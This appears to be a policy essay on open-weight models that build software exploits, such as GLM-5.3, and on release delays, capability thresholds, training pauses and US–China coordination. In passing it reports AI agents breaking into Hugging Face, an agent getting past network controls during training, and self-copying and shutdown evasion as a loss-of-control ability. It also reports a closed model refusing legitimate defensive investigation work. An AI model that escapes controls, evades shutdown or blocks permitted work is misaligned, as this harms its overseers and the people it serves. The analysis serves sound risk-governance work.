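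Successful break-ins are the better measure, but they take time to accumulate. Suppose attackers were breaking into 100 organisations a month through newly published flaws before GLM-5.3, and the number was already growing 5% a month. After two months, the old trend would give 110 break-ins a month, and an acceleration to 10% growth would give 121. That difference could easily be random, since monthly counts ordinarily vary by about ten either way. An immediate tripling would give about 300. Two months of data are therefore enough to rule out a large and immediate jump, but not to reveal an acceleration. After six months, the two growth rates would give 134 and 177, a clear difference.

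Even those figures would come late. In October, Google's threat researchers and Mandiant reported that attackers had compromised the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a backup program, between April and July. If that delay is typical, many break-ins from September and October will not become public until early 2027.

The timing and pattern of any rise would help show whether open models caused it. A rise that began in the spring would point to closed models or to trends older than both closed and open models. A rise that began in September and was strongest in software with public code and slow updates would fit the ability that Epoch AI demonstrated. Closed-source software is a less reliable comparison than it used to be, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes from compiled Windows programs.

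The identity of the attackers matters more than their number. If the same criminal groups and state agencies work faster, that is an acceleration, and defenders can respond by speeding up what they already do. It would be a step change if people with no record of skilled hacking began to complete attacks that used to need a specialist team, and investigators recovered open models from their machines. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to "work extra hard" and public infrastructure failing. A long outage at a hospital network or a power company would be an example of the second if it were traced to an attacker who could not have caused it without a downloaded model.

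## Can the developers who release weights be brought to hold back?

Defenders had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, including about two weeks in which Z.ai delayed the release. A longer delay would have given them more time. As of November 2026, the US government did not require even a two-week delay from anyone who publishes weights, and most proposals for a longer delay fail if one capable developer refuses. An agreement between the US and China could bind nearly all the developers concerned, but both governments have so far favoured open models.

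### Who could publish

Among the open-weight models in the tests described above, only GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Its nearest open rivals were also Chinese, from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model solved 105 of the 869 exploit-building tasks in ExploitGym within the shorter of two time limits, against 36 for Kimi K3. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models, and Google may, but they sell access and keep the weights. OpenAI did publish gpt-oss, after concluding that it fell below the company's High threshold. So the next release at this level probably depends on fewer than ten companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese.

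That count leaves out companies that start from somebody else's weights. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anysphere did not release the model's weights. Another company could repeat Z.ai's post-training on GLM-5.2 and publish the resulting weights, though few have the skill and the many training environments this requires.

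### Why they publish

Publishing weights helps Chinese companies win foreign customers who distrust them. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Airbnb told Reuters that all the Chinese models it uses are open and run only through approved American providers, which keeps its data separate. If those models were closed, Airbnb would have to send its customers' messages to their developers. Price also matters, since a November report by members of Congress, summarised by Uren, found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In August, 60% of the American requests passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share across all American use may be higher or lower, because OpenRouter's data covers only its own customers and leaves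 out models that companies run on their own machines.

The Chinese and American governments also encourage developers to release weights. China's president, Xi Jinping, has backed open weights, and the congressional report calls American reliance on Chinese models part of a "deliberate PRC strategy". A White House official told Reuters in November that the administration's policy was "strong support for" open-weight models, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lobbies for these models, which benefit Nvidia by spreading demand for its chips beyond a few large AI companies.

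Some developers present openness as a principle. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the slogan "no regional limits, technical access without borders", which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes.

The best argument for releasing weights is that defenders need the models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first asked a closed model to help it investigate. The model's guardrails blocked the work, so the company turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Z.ai defended GLM-5.3 similarly, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". According to Axios, it claims that GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied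 to Delangue, in an article by The Next Web, that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs do.

Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse them. It is weaker evidence for publishing models as strong as GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.2 was enough for Hugging Face. GLM-5.2 never took full control of a program in Anthropic's private exploit test. Closed developers can also give defenders versions with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI did for the researchers who found the PHP flaws. But defenders have to join such a programme before an emergency, and many small organisations won't have done so.

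The heads of the closed companies object to fewer kinds of releases than their critics often suggest. Anthropic's chief executive wrote on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (Amodei, 2026, *Our position on open-weights models*). He still refused to sign a letter from Huang that urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". He disagreed with its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as a counterexample, since he fears that a model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years.

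OpenAI did sign the letter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A company can oppose broad restrictions and still fear one kind of release, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that OpenAI is also said to be lobbying against open weights. Everyone in this argument except Papadatos has a commercial interest in his position. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and Hugging Face's business is hosting open ones.

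### What Z.ai held back

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for what it said would be about two weeks of safety checks and hardening. Meanwhile, it limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. KrASIA reports that Z.ai called this scheme "trusted access".

KIberblick's article *GLM-5.3* says the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, while a post by the Italian firm noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, says 25 August, which would make the wait before release 11 days. Either way the wait was short, because maintainers of open-source software were taking two weeks on average to fix one serious flaw. A partner who found a flaw on the first day could expect a fix at about the time the weights came out.

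It isn't clear what the wait achieved. The model card says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" but doesn't describe what the safety tests found or whether Z.ai changed the model because of them. The safeguards Z.ai shipped were weak, since Anthropic's researchers got past them with simple techniques at least 64% of the time.

The licence doesn't add much. It follows the MIT licence, a very permissive standard text, with one extra condition. Companies that sell access to models and, together with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition applies to the largest cloud companies, which are probably the best equipped to notice a customer planning an attack, and exempts smaller hosts. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller model that built a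 working exploit for about $20, carries the plain MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

Z.ai admits that once the weights are public it can't control how people modify or use them. Some people deliberately train away a model's refusals, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that ordinary users sometimes weaken them by accident while adapting the model to their own data. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. The paper cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although Meta's licence prohibited it.

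OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for access to their most capable hacking models, and have so far set no date for lifting the requirement. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can only decide how long to delay the release.

### What governments have asked of publishers

In the strongest government action of 2026, a US Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to disable two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer in the world on a Friday evening in June. By the next morning in Beijing, according to Nolan's *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*, Z.ai had launched GLM-5.2 to its subscribers and was promising to publish the weights the following week. The ban on Anthropic's models, which had ended by early August, could take effect within an evening because Anthropic ran them on servers it controlled. Once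 Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, nobody could have obeyed an order to disable that model for every user.

On 4 August officials described a new review scheme to the leading AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the scheme asks developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them for testing before release, but exempts open models made by American companies. Participation is voluntary, though executives thought refusing was risky. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the government can have access for up to 30 days before release, and open models that make a leap in ability might face review later.

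The term "state-of-the-art" makes this a vague frontier-tracking threshold, and Ramkumar's sources expected companies and officials to interpret it differently. Removing the exemption might not help much, because an American open model as good as GLM-5.3 would be months behind the best closed models, and its developer could fairly say that it wasn't state of the art.

American officials have threatened Chinese publishers without acting against them. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, they were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there was evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for distillation, according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.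 China rejects the accusation. By November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters could not tell whether the idea had much support.

These measures mainly address dependence on China, and reducing that dependence can make it harder to persuade developers to hold back weights. Members of Congress recommended building up American open-weight models, which Uren considers their best idea. This would reduce reliance on Chinese suppliers, but it would also increase the number of companies able and willing to release weights.

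The EU has the clearest legal power over publishers. Its AI Act exempts developers of openly licensed models from some paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. Its voluntary code of practice advises both open and closed developers to build in safeguards before release. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code emphasizes this stage because nobody can monitor open models well afterwards. However, GLM-5.3's base model probably falls below the 10^25 threshold, and an order to withdraw a model can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

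China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which cover open models, dealt mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights as of mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Graham Webster of Stanford told The Next Web's source that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. A Chinese developer could therefore comply with the rules on content and still publish a model that builds exploits. Z.ai seems to have chosen its two weeks itself.

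### What one refusal would do

A capability becomes public as soon as one developer that can build it chooses to publish it, so each proposal has to be judged by what happens when a developer refuses to hold back.

**Testing before release.** Amodei wants the US to require safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", and Senator Mark Warner has also called for mandatory tests. The law would bind American developers, but a Chinese developer could refuse testing and publish anyway. The US could then only stop companies in the country from using or hosting the model. Amodei argues against a ban because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and for the same reason this sanction wouldn't prevent misuse. The threat of losing American customers might still deter a developer from publishing an untested model, if it values them enough. The Free Press Journal's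 *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models* notes that Amodei accepts testing needs global support, including China's.

Testing has some value even when the publisher ignores the result. British and American officials tested Kimi K3 in July before its weights came out, with no treaty in place. If such a test found dangerous capabilities, defenders would at least know what was about to become available.

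Özcan and colleagues propose staged release, in which developers widen access to a model only after there is evidence that they can manage the risks. Suppose the first closed model reaches a dangerous capability level, developers A, B and C reach it 5, 7 and 9 months later, and each of the three has promised to wait before publishing its weights.

| Who breaks the promise | Month it becomes public, if the wait is six months | Month it becomes public, if the wait is two weeks |
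|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11 | 5.5 |
| C | 9 | 5.5 |
| B | 7 | 5.5 |
| A | 5 | 5 |

A long wait gains time only until the next unwilling developer publishes. A two-week wait works even if B or C refuses to wait, because neither is ready yet, but it gains almost nothing. If A expects B to publish in month 7, holding out until month 11 would lose A customers and protect nobody after month 7, so A will probably publish by month 7 too. Z.ai's delay was about as long as one would expect from a company with competitors close behind.

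**A US–China understanding on non-state misuse.** In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of an unofficial US–China dialogue discuss cooperation that would not affect the two countries' rivalry. Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines, shared information about people who try to misuse models, and an emergency channel. The guidelines would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which criminals seek out the country whose models have the weakest restrictions. Two Chinese contributors, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, broadly agree, because the same criminals could attack banks, power grids and hospitals in both countries.

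Chan's guidelines concern guardrails on what a deployed model will answer, which don't hold once its weights are published. To cover open weights, the two governments would have to agree on which models nobody may publish, and for how long. Agreement would be hardest here. Qi wants controls on specific high-risk uses and warns against "broad limitations on capability diffusion". In hacking, the two are difficult to separate. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to program better, its exploit skills also grew. A rule against publishing models that are good at building exploits would hold back the best open coding models, which are much of what Chinese companies offer foreign customers.

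Such a rule would also have advantages that MIRI's treaty lacks. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor, observes that computers and biological laboratories are harder to inspect than nuclear plants because they have no large, distinctive footprint. That is a serious problem for a ban on training but matters much less for a ban on publishing, since inspectors can find any model that the public can download. Each government could also punish a company on its own territory that refused to comply, which neither testing rules in one country nor voluntary waiting can achieve.

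If either government refused, the arrangement would end, because the other would have little reason to restrain its own companies while its rival's companies took their customers. Washington would also be asking Beijing for more than it asks of American developers, whose open models are exempt even from a voluntary review. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Zheng recalls that an earlier one, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive. Later that year the two presidents did agree that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement didn't require either country's companies to give up customers.

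Zheng considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient, and wants it to grow into a wider agreement through the United Nations. An agreement between the two alone could gain only as much time as their lead over the best developer elsewhere allows. France's Mistral, for example, is known for publishing its weights. The agreement also couldn't recall models that are already public, so a company in a third country could take GLM-5.3 and train it further.

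Amodei's other two proposals, tighter chip controls and action against industrial-scale distillation, do not need the consent of developers who release weights, because they delay when a developer can build the model at all. One more developer's refusal to hold back therefore weakens them less. Critics quoted by The Decoder argue that cutting off chips mainly helps China's own chip industry grow, and Z.ai already gives instructions for running GLM-5.3 on Huawei's Ascend processors. Chip controls would also be least effective against Z.ai's approach, which needed no new pre-training run.

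## Which design holds up when open models follow within months?

Chip controls and curbs on distillation may slow the developers who publish weights, but governments also need a rule that still makes sense once a capable open model arrives. A rule can hold up in the sense that officials can still find the models it covers and make their developers comply, or in the sense that it still prevents the harm it was meant to prevent. Officials could probably apply a frontier-tracking threshold for many years, but criminals would still get each dangerous ability a few months after the leading developers. A fixed-capability threshold would keep an ability from criminals only until somebody published a model that had it. Either design mostly delays misuse, and the value of the delay depends on how fast defenders can work.

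### Applying a rule and preventing harm

If a government had adopted a fixed-capability threshold on 7 April 2026, set at the level of exploit building that worried Anthropic in Mythos Preview, officials could have enforced it for 143 days. It would have prevented harm during that time because only a few closed developers had models above the threshold, and they could refuse requests and close accounts. Since about 28 August, anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3. Officials could still order the next developer to comply, but a criminal would use the model that was already public. Enforcement would cost more as more developers reached the threshold, and it would prevent almost nothing.

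A fixed threshold might prevent harm for longer in biology, where developers can filter the dangerous knowledge out of an open model without losing many customers.

A frontier-tracking threshold stays easier to apply because old models drop out of it, but for the same reason it does little against criminals. It works better for rivalry between states, since a rival seven months behind is still behind, however capable its models are.

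### What a delay of four, seven or twelve months buys

If open-weight models trail the frontier by L months, anyone can download a model at a given capability level L months after the frontier first reaches it. A regulator who raises the threshold with the frontier keeps the newest models under control and may help the leaders stay L months ahead. The older level still becomes public on the same date unless L increases.

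Defenders also need to know D, the number of months they need after t to put their defences in place. If D is larger than L, people are exposed for D − L months. The table starts on 7 April 2026. Its values of four and seven months are the ends of AISI's range for hacking. Twelve months is near the top of Epoch AI's range for the gap in general ability between Chinese and American models, which ran from 4 to 14 months and averaged seven.

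| L | April level becomes public | Open-source fixes by then | Exposure if D = 3 | Exposure if D = 9 | Exposure if D = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 August 2026 | about 450 | none | 5 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 7 November 2026 | about 790 | none | 2 months | 17 months |
| 12 months | 7 April 2027 | about 1,350 | none | none | 12 months |

The fixes column uses a rate of 26 a week, the recent pace of repair for open-source flaws reported by Anthropic. In early November, 4,458 of those flaws were still unfixed, so a year's delay at that pace would leave most of them open. Doubling the pace would produce as many fixes as doubling L, and a government can pay for maintainers without China's agreement.

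Lengthening L also gives only a one-time benefit. Defenders get more notice of each new danger, but the number of new dangers per year depends on how fast the frontier moves. If a large jump comes every six months and the same team needs nine months to deal with each one, the team falls further behind however long L is.

A frontier-tracking rule could lengthen L if it governed publication. Suppose nobody could publish a model until six months after the frontier first reached its level of general ability. An L of four months would become six, while an L of seven or twelve would stay the same. But the rule would also apply to harmless models, so it would delay a better translation model as long as a better exploit builder. With a test for the dangerous ability, a regulator could impose the wait only on models that have it.

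*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes the backward gap (how long ago the frontier had what the follower has now) from the forward gap (how long until the follower has what the frontier has now). Testers usually measure the backward gap, so published lags are not quite L, which is the forward gap. The two are equal if the gap is stable. If it is changing, the delay for today's best closed model will equal the backward gap on the day an open model matches it. For example, if a six-month lag today widens to nine months by next summer, open models will take nine months to match today's frontier abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that curbs on chip rental and distillation could widen the Chinese lag from between three and six months to nine.

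### Five stresses on the two designs

The model assumes that L is stable and that nobody breaks the rules. The table drops those assumptions one at a time.

| Stress | Fixed-capability threshold | Frontier-tracking threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training gets cheaper faster | More developers to police each year, and the level becomes public sooner | Workload hardly changes, but the rule drops each ability sooner |
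| One capable publisher refuses | Stops preventing misuse of that ability | Still applies to everyone else, and the leaders keep their lead |
| Someone steals a leader's weights | L falls to zero for the thief, and for everyone if the thief publishes | The lead disappears until the leader trains something better |
| Leaders keep new models internal | Works only if developers must test before internal use | The regulator sets the line too low and may never examine the best models |
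| The frontier slows down | The line stays put and fewer new dangers arrive | The line stops, more models crowd in behind it, and the lead may shrink |

Theft damages each design differently. If a rival state steals a model and keeps it secret, the leader may recover its advantage with its next model a few months later. If the thief publishes the weights, the dangerous capability becomes permanently public. Both kinds of rule should therefore include security against theft, which is one of the few measures that helps with misuse, rivalry and loss of control.

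Keeping models internal makes the frontier harder to see, but it may also lengthen L. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the measured American lead because US companies often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release quickly. It also predicts that longer waits before public release would preserve or even widen the lead, because followers would have fewer fresh models to learn from. Mythos Preview is evidence against that prediction, since only selected partners could use it and GLM-5.3 still came close to it at exploit building within five months. This evidence isn't decisive, because Z.ai could have learned from other American models that were on general sale.

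### What happens when the leaders slow down

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its post "Path to Astra". In September it paused training of its latest models after an agent got past the network controls in a training run. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in 2026.

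Between OpenAI's two pauses, on 12 September, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he wants companies to have time to improve their safeguards and let outside evaluators check them, but doesn't want to halt training. He would start with evaluators embedded in the companies, then move to coordination among companies in democracies, and finally to global coordination. He also accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that haven't slowed would overtake them. Qian quotes him at length on this limit in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

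That limit is right if followers keep their speed when the leaders stop, but a good deal of evidence suggests they wouldn't. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly move faster than the boat but can't overtake it. ChinaTalk estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They benefit from distillation, ideas that leak out of American companies, and cheaper access to training data for which the leaders paid a premium. The article draws partly on IFP, which estimates that leading US companies have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese rivals. That should give them a 13-month lead, but IFP calculates that distillation closes about half of it.

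Suppose a follower matches each level 7 months after the leaders if it can learn from their models. If it works alone, it would reach the level 14 months after the date the leaders would have reached it without a pause. The next dangerous level then spreads as follows, counting from that date.

| Length of pause | Leaders reach the level | Open models reach it | Notice for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
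| None | month 0 | month 7 | 7 months |
| 3 months | month 3 | month 10 | 7 months |
| 7 months | month 7 | month 14 | 7 months |
| 10 months | month 10 | month 14 | 4 months |
| 14 months | month 14 | month 14 | none |

For the first seven months, a pause delays the dangerous ability for everyone and costs defenders no notice. After that, each further month of pause shortens the notice by a month and delays the open model no further. (A level that the leaders have already reached is a different matter, because a pause does nothing to stop followers from catching up with it.)

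The model also shows a tension in Amodei's programme, which combines pacing with a crackdown on distillation. If the crackdown worked perfectly, followers would be working alone. An open model would reach the level in month 14 whether or not the leaders paused, so a three-month pause would cut the defenders' notice from 14 months to 11. The leaders would still gain three months for their own safety work, which is what Amodei mainly wants. But a pause delays open models, which outsiders could misuse, only to the extent that open-model developers depend on the leaders.

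It is uncertain how much followers depend on distilling leading models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let the company surpass it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, which found that distillation had spread from academic research into mainstream industry. But Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in written testimony that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, pointing to original work that American researchers recognise. Followers also benefit from learning that something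 is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. A pause would also remove such hints, so a lone follower might need more than 14 months.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is also harder to block in hacking than in mathematics. Anthropic has said that hiding its models' reasoning, along with other defences, reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But ChinaTalk points out that when a model writes and tests code on a customer's machine, its sequence of actions stays visible. Other developers can train on those actions and check the results by running the code. Building exploits is similar to ordinary coding, so these defences may be least effective for hacking, which caused the most alarm.

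The pauses of 2026 are a poor test of this because they were short and covered only some training, and other companies carried on. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the leading American model scored 65 on a broad index, against 47 for the leading Chinese one, and that Chinese developers had fallen further behind. But the index had recently changed its methods, and new limits on chip rental and distillation arrived in the same months. Nothing suggests that the pauses let anyone catch up, but a two-week pause at one company could hardly have had a visible effect.

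A lasting limit on compute would strain the leaders' position more, though perhaps less than people expect. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives them a 13-month lead, each halving of their compute shortens that lead by about 3¼ months. American companies could then, in principle, give up half their training compute and keep about three-quarters of the lead it gives them.

It's unclear whether any lead would feel large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A policy that waits for a sufficient lead without defining one will probably never begin. Lengthening L also carries a political risk. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Beijing could respond to harsher chip or distillation measures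 by restricting rare earth exports.

### Can the strongest models protect people from weaker ones?

If the best models could reliably defend against last year's, a frontier-tracking rule would prevent misuse, because defenders would always have the better tool. Toner thinks defending with newer models can work "to some extent in some cases", and gives the examples of GPT-6-level defence against GPT-5-level hacking and vaccines developed with Claude 5 against viruses engineered with Claude 4. She treats it as one way to use the adaptation buffer.

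The best case for it is software whose maker can fix it centrally and ship the fix quickly. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla used Mythos to complete 14 months' worth of fixes in 30 days. A cloud company can fix its own service for every customer at once. For such software, D can be weeks, well below even the shortest L.

Automated tools for finding flaws are also a precedent. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these tools have been "superhuman" for years and are free to download. Defenders adopted them and had a structural advantage because they have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

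But a better model doesn't find every flaw. GLM-5.3 exploited an unpublished Firefox flaw after Mozilla had searched the browser with several stronger models. If a program has 300 exploitable flaws and its maker fixes 98% of them, six remain. Published fixes also help attackers. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview turned 18 recent Firefox fixes into 8 working exploits. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

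The defender's advantage may also shrink with time. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Once a cheap model can find every flaw worth exploiting in a program, a stronger one adds little, and the defender's remaining advantage is that it can run more copies. Skilled use matters too. Drew Dennison of Semgrep, a software security company, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that the biggest differences in his company's tests came less from the choice of model than from the software around it, which directs it to the right parts of the code. Skilled use helps a well-organised criminal group as much as a well-staffed security team.

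Defence is slower where it depends on people or physical things. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as systems at real risk. These organisations often run old software, have few specialists, and can't easily shut a system down to update it. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report from late October that cyber responders were strained, although he takes this as a sign that the system was working.

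In biology, a better model might shorten vaccine design, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients. Most of the measures Toner sketches for biology, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and screening orders for synthetic DNA, don't need a better model, but they do need years of building and spending. If D is two years, even the twelve-month delay in the table leaves a year of exposure. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military technologies which found that the balance between attack and defence varies widely, and that some technologies, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. Some AI abilities may also favour the attacker, and keeping the leaders ahead would not make up for that.

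The argument therefore holds for browsers and large online services, fails for pandemics, and is doubtful for most of what lies between.

### A danger test that starts a clock

A government could use fixed thresholds for misuse and a separate frontier-tracking threshold for rivalry between states and loss of control. It would need both because fixed thresholds don't last and frontier-tracking ones stop covering old abilities. For misuse, the government would publish a short list of dangerous abilities, such as building complete exploits for software the model hasn't seen, with a fixed test for each. The first model anywhere to pass a test would start a waiting period of, say, six or nine months. During that time, nobody could publish the weights of a model that passes, developers of closed models would have to keep the ability behind filters, and vetted defenders would get access. When the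 period ended, developers could publish the weights.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview was a private version of this, but it set no timetable for anyone else. In *Claude Mythos #2*, a post from April, thezvi reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in free credits for partners, and that industry had to organise the response by itself because many senior US officials had insisted such a model would never happen. With a public list and a trigger, officials would at least have known in advance what to do on 7 April.

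If an open model is ready L months after the clock starts, a T-month clock delays its publication by T − L months, or not at all if L is longer than T. A six-month clock starting on 7 April would have run until 7 October. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, so the clock would have delayed them by about 40 days, enough time for about 150 more open-source fixes at the recent pace. A nine-month clock would have delayed them by about 130 days.

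If Z.ai had refused to wait, the clock would have delayed nothing, but defensive work could still have started on the day a model passed the test, since it needs nobody else's agreement. This is the mixed design's main advantage over a permanent ban, which loses its whole purpose once one developer publishes. The mixed design also answers Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that supporters of restrictions say in advance where they would stop.

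The clock needs a clear starting signal, which exists in hacking but barely exists in biology. In biology, the regulator would probably have to start the clock when a developer can no longer rule out the ability, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The laboratory trial later found no clear benefit to novices, so that might have been a false alarm. A false alarm would restrict models for a known number of months under a clock, but for far longer under an indefinite ban. For defences that are slow to build, the regulator should also start the work when the ability is forecast, before any model passes the test. Waiting for a model to pass would leave far too little of a two-year D.

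The delay should end on a fixed date rather than when defences are ready. At the recent pace, the backlog of open-source repairs will last for years, so waiting for it to clear would bring back the indefinite regime that the delay was supposed to replace. A date also gives defenders a deadline, and a single extension, decided in public, would allow for a bad surprise.

The first model to pass is hard to identify. A frontier-tracking rule based on compute would have missed GLM-5.3, whose ability came from post-training on a fairly small base model. Officials could catch many of these models by also testing any model that is about to become one of the best open-weight models, whatever compute it used. AISI already tests leading open-weight models, but to start a clock in time, it would have to test them before the weights are public.

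Toner's reasons for separating the two kinds of target also support using both. Besides chip controls, she sees promise in chip firmware as a way to verify a US–China agreement on advanced AI, though she expects it to fail against terrorists. Her doubts about adapting to loss of control are a reason to examine the newest systems before they are widely used. Embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes could do this, and the regulator would need to cover only about 15 new models a year.

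Loss of control doesn't belong entirely under the frontier-tracking threshold, however. If researchers showed that one ability, such as copying itself to other machines and evading shutdown, was enough for a disaster, a cheap model with that ability would be as dangerous as an expensive one, so the ability would belong on the fixed list. A temporary limit would be the wrong response, because it would work only if defences were ready in time. Barnett's case for a permanent limit is strongest for this kind of ability, even though such a limit would be hard to enforce.

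### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' own policies account for unwilling developers. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its required safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

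Anthropic's clause concerns development more than release. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

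In the delay model, OpenAI's clause takes effect mostly after t + L, when an ability is already public and a filter on one company's service prevents little. It resembles the Diffusion Framework's decision to stop controlling closed models once an open one was as good. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 tools keeps its definition of danger from changing as open models improve, but this clause lets its response change. The response could change a lot, because GLM-5.3's safeguards are so weak that a promise to stay more protective would be very easy to keep. The condition on overall risk would then be the only meaningful limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that condition.

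Anthropic's clause applies at time t, when an ability is new and a pause could still gain something, so this exception gives up more than the other. The reasoning behind it is still sound, since a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. In April, Mythos Preview was ahead of every other public or announced model at hacking, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up within weeks. On that evidence, a significant lead over every competitor is rare and short. Anthropic would seldom be in the position its policy describes, and as Qian found in Washington, people can always decide that the lead isn't yet big enough.

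Both clauses would do less damage if each covered one ability at a time. A company could promise to keep its safeguards on exploit building until an open-weight model passed a named independent test, and to keep its safeguards on every other ability regardless of the result. Under a clock, it could promise to keep the exploit-building safeguards at least until time ran out. Other companies and the government could check either promise without agreeing on who was ahead.
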